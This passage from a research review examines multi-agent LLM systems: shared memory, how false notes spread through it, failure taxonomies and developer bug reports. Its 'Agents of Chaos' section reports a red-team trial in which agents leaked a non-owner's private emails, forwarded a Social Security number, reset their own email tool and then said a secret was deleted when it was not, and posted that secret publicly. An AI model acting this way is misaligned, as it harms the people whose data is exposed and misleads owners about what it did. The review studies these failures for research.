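Memory also made individual steps more reliable. On the hardest tasks, the all-GPT-4o team averaged 26.5 steps without memory, and 27.5% of them failed because of wrong tool use. When every agent had memory, the team averaged 22.2 steps and 22.5% failed, so the number of failed steps per task fell from about seven to five.

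Workers running smaller models needed more precise retrieval. The simplest method retrieves a worker's entries from past tasks that resemble the new task as a whole, even though their subtasks may differ. When the system instead searched for each subtask separately, worker memory alone raised success from 35.3% to about 40%. When every agent ran GPT-4o-mini, giving all of them memory raised success from 24.8% to 38.2%. But all of the memories came from GPT-4o's successful runs, so this doesn't show that a weak team can learn as much from its own experience.

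### Who can read it and who receives it

Wu and colleagues got their best coding results by keeping the agents' memories separate, while Han and colleagues got their best results by giving the orchestrator records of the whole team's work. These results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Wu and colleagues varied which store an agent could search. Han and colleagues used one collection of past runs and varied which agents received entries from it. Their Excel agent got the Excel parts of a past task, so it didn't have to sort through the email agent's work. In both studies, an agent may do best with entries that fit its job, which for an orchestrator means the whole task.

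Han and colleagues also tested Synapse, an older method that gives every agent the complete record of similar tasks. With GPT-4o in every role, Synapse did about as well as LEGOMem (58.1% against 58.4%). With GPT-4o-mini in every role, it did worse (32.2% against 38.2%). That gap is close to the margin of error, though, and the two methods store records in different formats. Stronger models may be better at ignoring entries meant for other agents. If so, the advantage of private stores that Wu and colleagues found with Qwen3-32B may shrink with a stronger model.

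In *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents did best with a mix of private and shared memory. Each agent worked alone on the same kind of simulated household task, but in a different place. It kept local details private, such as where the kettle is, and shared general procedures, such as filling a kettle before heating it. In rooms with unfamiliar layouts, Qwen3-32B succeeded on 89.6% of tasks with private memory, 97.1% with shared memory and 97.9% with both. The shared procedures clearly helped, but adding private memory made too little difference to mean much.

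Liao and colleagues also filtered what went into the shared store. They estimated a cautious lower limit on each procedure's success rate and shared the procedure only if that limit was at least 0.35. A procedure that worked in its only trial has a limit of 0.27 and stays private, but with two successes in two trials the limit rises to 0.43 and the procedure is shared. Using the plain success rate instead of the lower limit let in 736 procedures rather than 426 and lowered success by 1.4 to 2.3 points.

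Selecting entries for the current step mattered more. When the program inserted five private and five shared entries every time, success fell by 10.7 points in familiar layouts and 16.1 in unfamiliar ones, even though the agent saw more of its memory.

### When a shared entry is false

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after a false claim enters a shared store. Six agents worked through fictional scenarios for six rounds, and some of the information they received was false. A rule determined which of their claims were stored. A separate agent then answered a question using only the store.

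If the store held one false claim on the subject and no true one, that agent repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. It had no other source and no sign that anything was wrong, so this doesn't mean that agents prefer false claims. When the store also held a true claim, the agent gave only the false value in 15% of 160 tests and both values in another 29%. When there were three or more false claims and one true claim, it gave only the false value 42% of the time. The tester's gift-card note is therefore most dangerous if no other agent has written about gift cards.

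Keeping every claim private prevented false answers, but the agent that relied on the shared store then had nothing to answer from. Li and colleagues tested several rules between the extremes:

- Accepting only claims from official sources cut false answers to between 6% and 9%, with 58% to 65% of answers correct. But when the researchers labelled a reworded false claim as official, false answers rose to 70%.
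- Requiring two independent sources blocked exact copies of a claim, but let through most reworded ones. This rule admitted only 5% to 13% of true claims, and 12% to 31% of false ones.
- Even a rule with perfect knowledge of who had copied whom admitted 95% of false claims that came from two independent sources.

The coding team has a better option for some notes, because the tester can run a gift-card refund before it saves anything.

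Agents that read a shared store may also repeat its contents, making a false claim look well supported. To test this, Li and colleagues stopped the agents from reading the store but still let them add to it. With Claude Opus 5, the number of claims per scenario fell from 8.3 to 2.2, but the number of false entries hardly changed, from 28 to 27. Most of the extra claims agents made when they could read the store were therefore repetition, and the false entries came from the information the agents had received. The store accepted every claim, so the test doesn't show whether repetition would get more false claims past a rule based on how many agents agree.

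Other evidence on how errors spread through shared memory is thin. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 study in which harmful content spread more readily through shared memory than through independent memories. It also cites *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) as finding that a biased evaluator's preferences pass to later agents through stored examples, and that no level of contamination is safe. Liu's results are much narrower. A preference for long answers passed to later agents with an older DeepSeek model, but not with a newer one or with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Liu tested only once. A preference for citing authorities did not pass to later agents in any of 15 controlled runs.

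These experiments measured answers and writing habits rather than completed work. None compared private, shared and mixed stores by planting a false note in a coding team's memory and counting the later tasks that failed.

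## Do failures in deployed agent teams match the experiments?

A fault-injection experiment covers only the faults its designers thought of. Records of failures, such as bug reports and transcripts, can reveal other faults, including defects in the software around the model. But they can't show how often a system fails unless someone also counts the runs that succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's agent called tools in 10,000 conversations and retrieved notes in 100. The log lists 40 refunds that failed because of a wrong tool call and 10 that failed because of an outdated note. Tool calls caused more failures in total, but the failure rate was 0.4% for conversations with tool calls and 10% for those with retrieved notes.

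Records also omit failures that nobody notices. If the agent files a return for Mei Davis's lamp instead of her bottle, no program reports an error, and the mistake enters the log only if she complains.

Little public evidence comes from agent teams that work for real customers. The main sources are transcripts of benchmark runs, bug reports from software projects and a laboratory trial with live agents.

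### Fourteen ways to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of team failures. Six experts spent more than 20 hours each reading 150 transcripts from five team systems and naming the failures they saw. Three annotators then labelled samples separately and revised the definitions until they agreed closely (0.88 after correcting for chance). OpenAI's o1 model labelled 1,642 transcripts of coding, maths and general assistance tasks from seven systems. In a check against human labels, o1 found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of its labels were correct.

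| Group | Failures and their shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeats finished steps (15.7%); doesn't recognize when to stop (12.4%); breaks the task's requirements (11.8%); loses the conversation history (2.8%); steps outside its role (1.5%) | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acts against its own reasoning (13.2%); drifts from the task (7.4%); doesn't ask for clarification (6.8%); restarts the conversation (2.2%); ignores another agent (1.9%); withholds information (0.85%) | 32.4% |
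| Verification | Checks wrongly (9.1%); checks partly or not at all (8.2%); ends too early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

A run can have several labels, and the shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of labels rather than runs. Most of these failures could also happen to an agent that works alone. The clearest exceptions are ignoring another agent, withholding information and stepping outside a role, which together account for only 4% of the labels. The data don't include single-agent runs on the same tasks, so we can't tell how many of the other failures teamwork caused.

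The shares also come from old models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two hundred runs used CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023, and averaged 6.9 labels each, compared with 2.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the same two systems. CodeLlama-7b lost the conversation history in 69 of those runs, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost it in one run.

Team design also mattered. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, ChatDev failed to recognize when to stop in 94 of 100 runs, while MetaGPT did so in 3 of 100. The overall share of 12.4% is therefore of little use for estimating how often either system fails this way.

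A run can succeed despite a labeled failure. In a smaller comparison, successful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT averaged about 1.0 to 1.1 labels, and failed runs about 1.3 to 1.4. Not knowing when to stop appeared only in failed runs, so Cemri and colleagues describe it as a more "fatal" failure, but their percentages imply only two runs with this failure in each system.

They also argue that many failures come from the design of the system and not only from the model. To test this, they changed ChatDev so that only senior agents could end a discussion, and success rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. In another version, the work continued until the agent playing the chief technology officer was satisfied, and success reached 40.6%. With 32 tasks, these gains are three and five more successes, which could be luck.

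A test with 200 maths questions and six repeats gives better evidence. A clearer prompt that asked for a check raised a GPT-4 team's accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Reorganizing the team around a solver, a coder and a verifier gave 85.5%, which was not a significant improvement. With GPT-4o, the two changes helped about equally. The clearer prompt therefore helped at least as much as the new team structure.

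Later studies have applied MAST to newer models and other kinds of team. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses MAST to describe errors in teams that run on GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches three failures to its categories but finds that one of them, in which agents settle on a midpoint between their views, doesn't fit any single category well.

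MAST's categories fit less well when agents belong to different owners and keep their information private. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three MAST failures (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) don't arise there because they depend on the agents sharing one process. Other failures, such as an agent never discovering that another has a useful ability, have no match in MAST.

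### What developers report

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied problems that developers had reported on GitHub. They collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern teams of agents, and a manual review reduced these to 944.

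The table shows five of Rehman and colleagues' 17 categories, with the number of times each main cause and fix appeared. The researchers could identify a cause for 57% of the issues and a fix for 45%.

| Problem | Share of issues | Main causes | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and execution | 22.0% | Workflow (65), agent set-up (10) | Workflow (38), error handling (14) |
| Memory and state | 14.7% | Memory (43), workflow (16) | Storage and memory management (23), workflow (17) |
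| Tools | 9.2% | Tool integration (23), workflow (18) | Tool integration (12), workflow (10) |
| Integration with other components | 6.7% | Integration (17), tool integration (11) | Settings (7), tool integration (7) |
| Communication | 2.6% | Communication (11), workflow (3) | Communication (4), workflow (3) |

Rehman and colleagues counted failed handovers between agents under orchestration, which makes the low share for communication misleading. Adding those 62 issues to the communication problems gives about 9% of the total. Requests for new features, which aren't failures, make up 13.2% of the sample.

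Other category boundaries are just as uncertain. In one CrewAI issue, a manager agent passes structured data to a tool that expects plain text. The study cites this issue as an orchestration problem in one place and a tool problem in another.

The sample may also leave out most of the relevant issues. In a trial on 500 random issues, two researchers judged that 102, or 20%, concerned teams. At that rate, the full collection should contain about 4,700, five times the final sample. An earlier trial on 100 issues found 11, which still implies about 2,500. If the filter missed some types of problem more than others, the share reported for each type is also wrong.

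### Software defects that look like model errors

A software defect can make a team fail even if the model does everything right. In one project, a program that should have run several agents in sequence stopped after the first. In another, the final record left out updates from agents that had worked in parallel. A model error, by contrast, is a wrong choice by a model that has the right information and working tools.

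A model's mistake and a fault in the program around it can look the same to a user. Someone reported that agents in PraisonAI kept using the web address example.com instead of the one they had received. Rehman and colleagues attributed this to the program, which had not passed the address from the agent's memory to its tools, so the tools used a default. To a user, the model would seem to be ignoring instructions. If the shop's program failed in the same way, it could send Mei Davis's bottle to her March address even though the model had correctly chosen the June one.

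A change to the software can also prevent a model error. One AutoGen team stopped only when the model wrote a particular word, which it didn't always do. The recorded fix was to end the conversation with a function instead.

Rehman and colleagues classify only 1.6% of the issues as model problems, and they conclude that most orchestration issues come from weak coordination rather than the limitations of individual agents. Bug reports can't establish that conclusion, because developers tend to report problems that a project can fix in its code. Someone whose agent misreads a refund policy has little reason to file a report. Errors that occur only in some runs are also harder to diagnose, and 27 of 128 unsolved issues involved problems that were difficult to reproduce.

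MAST doesn't separate the two kinds of failure either. An agent may repeat a step because the model failed to use the record of it, or because the program had deleted that record.

### Live agents with tools, memory and contact

The bug reports rarely show what happens when an agent's tools, memory and contacts interact over several days. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, control of a computer and files for storing memories. The agents could also edit the files containing their own instructions. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5. Each had a human owner and could talk to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. The agents weren't a team in the usual sense, because they didn't share a task.

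Over two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper presents 11 case studies and doesn't try to estimate failure rates, since one example is enough to show that a weakness exists.

Some serious failures required only an agent with tools and a person who made an improper request. An agent called Ash gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

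One incident started with tools and later came to involve memory and other agents:

1. A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner told it a secret by email and asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its email program instead.
2. Ash reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website, but Ash could no longer use its email.
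3. The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarize the previous day and post about it. Ash revealed on Moltbook, a social network for agents, that the secret existed.
4. Another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" and accused it of stealing credentials.

The damage to the email program required only a tool. The post also required a record of the day before, and the accusation required contact between agents. Shapira and colleagues also report unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another and libellous claims that agents shared, which by definition require contact. But the researchers were looking for weaknesses and didn't compare the same attack with and without memory or contact, so the cases don't show how much either added to the risk.

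Ordinary software faults affected this trial too. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people had to restart them or tell the agents to check their email.

Agents could also come into contact without anyone planning it. Suppose the shop runs two refund agents that are meant to work separately but can both write to the same folder. If one leaves notes there and the other acts on them, the two form a team, and tests of each agent alone would not cover their interaction.

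### Where records and experiments differ

Records and experiments both show that teams lose information when agents hand over work. Yang and Shi's database agent refused or diverted 41% of the orders it received, and handovers are the most common orchestration problem in the bug reports. Both sources also show that memory can fail before a model reads it. Son and colleagues' system saved its reasoning but never retrieved it, and bug reports describe similar faults, such as stored state that the next agent can't access.

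The experiments and the bug reports give different pictures of tool errors. Experiments with long tool lists mostly measure whether the model picks the right tool. In the bug reports, 69 of about 87 tool problems were calls that failed while running or went to the wrong function because of a faulty set-up. At most 18 involved a tool that an agent shouldn't have used or arguments in the wrong form. Wrong choices could still be common in practice, because a successful call to the wrong tool may go unnoticed, while a failed call produces an error message that a developer can report.

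Failure to stop is common in the records, but experiments seldom inject it. Repeated steps and failures to recognize the end of a task make up 28% of the MAST labels, and the bug reports include endless loops. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed systems, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. But none of the 15 faults that Jia, Deng and colleagues injected makes an agent continue after its work is done. Experiments can also give too little attention to poor verification, which accounts for almost a quarter of the MAST labels. *LumiMAS* (2025), which tests ways of monitoring teams, acknowledges that the failures it studies have little to do with verification.

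Some failures are easier to find in experiments. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list six ways a team of agents under one organization can fail. In one, agents built on similar models share the same weakness. In another, agents reinforce one another's errors until they reach a false consensus. Neither failure produces an error message, and the agents' agreement looks like success in a log, but an experimenter who knows the right answer can detect both. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend combining simulations with observations of real use, and increasing a system's exposure to possible harm in stages.

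The live trial also tested how agents respond to requests from people who have no right to make them. The agents revealed private emails by carrying out such requests. The customer-service experiments leave this out, since the simulated customer in τ-bench wants help with their own order.
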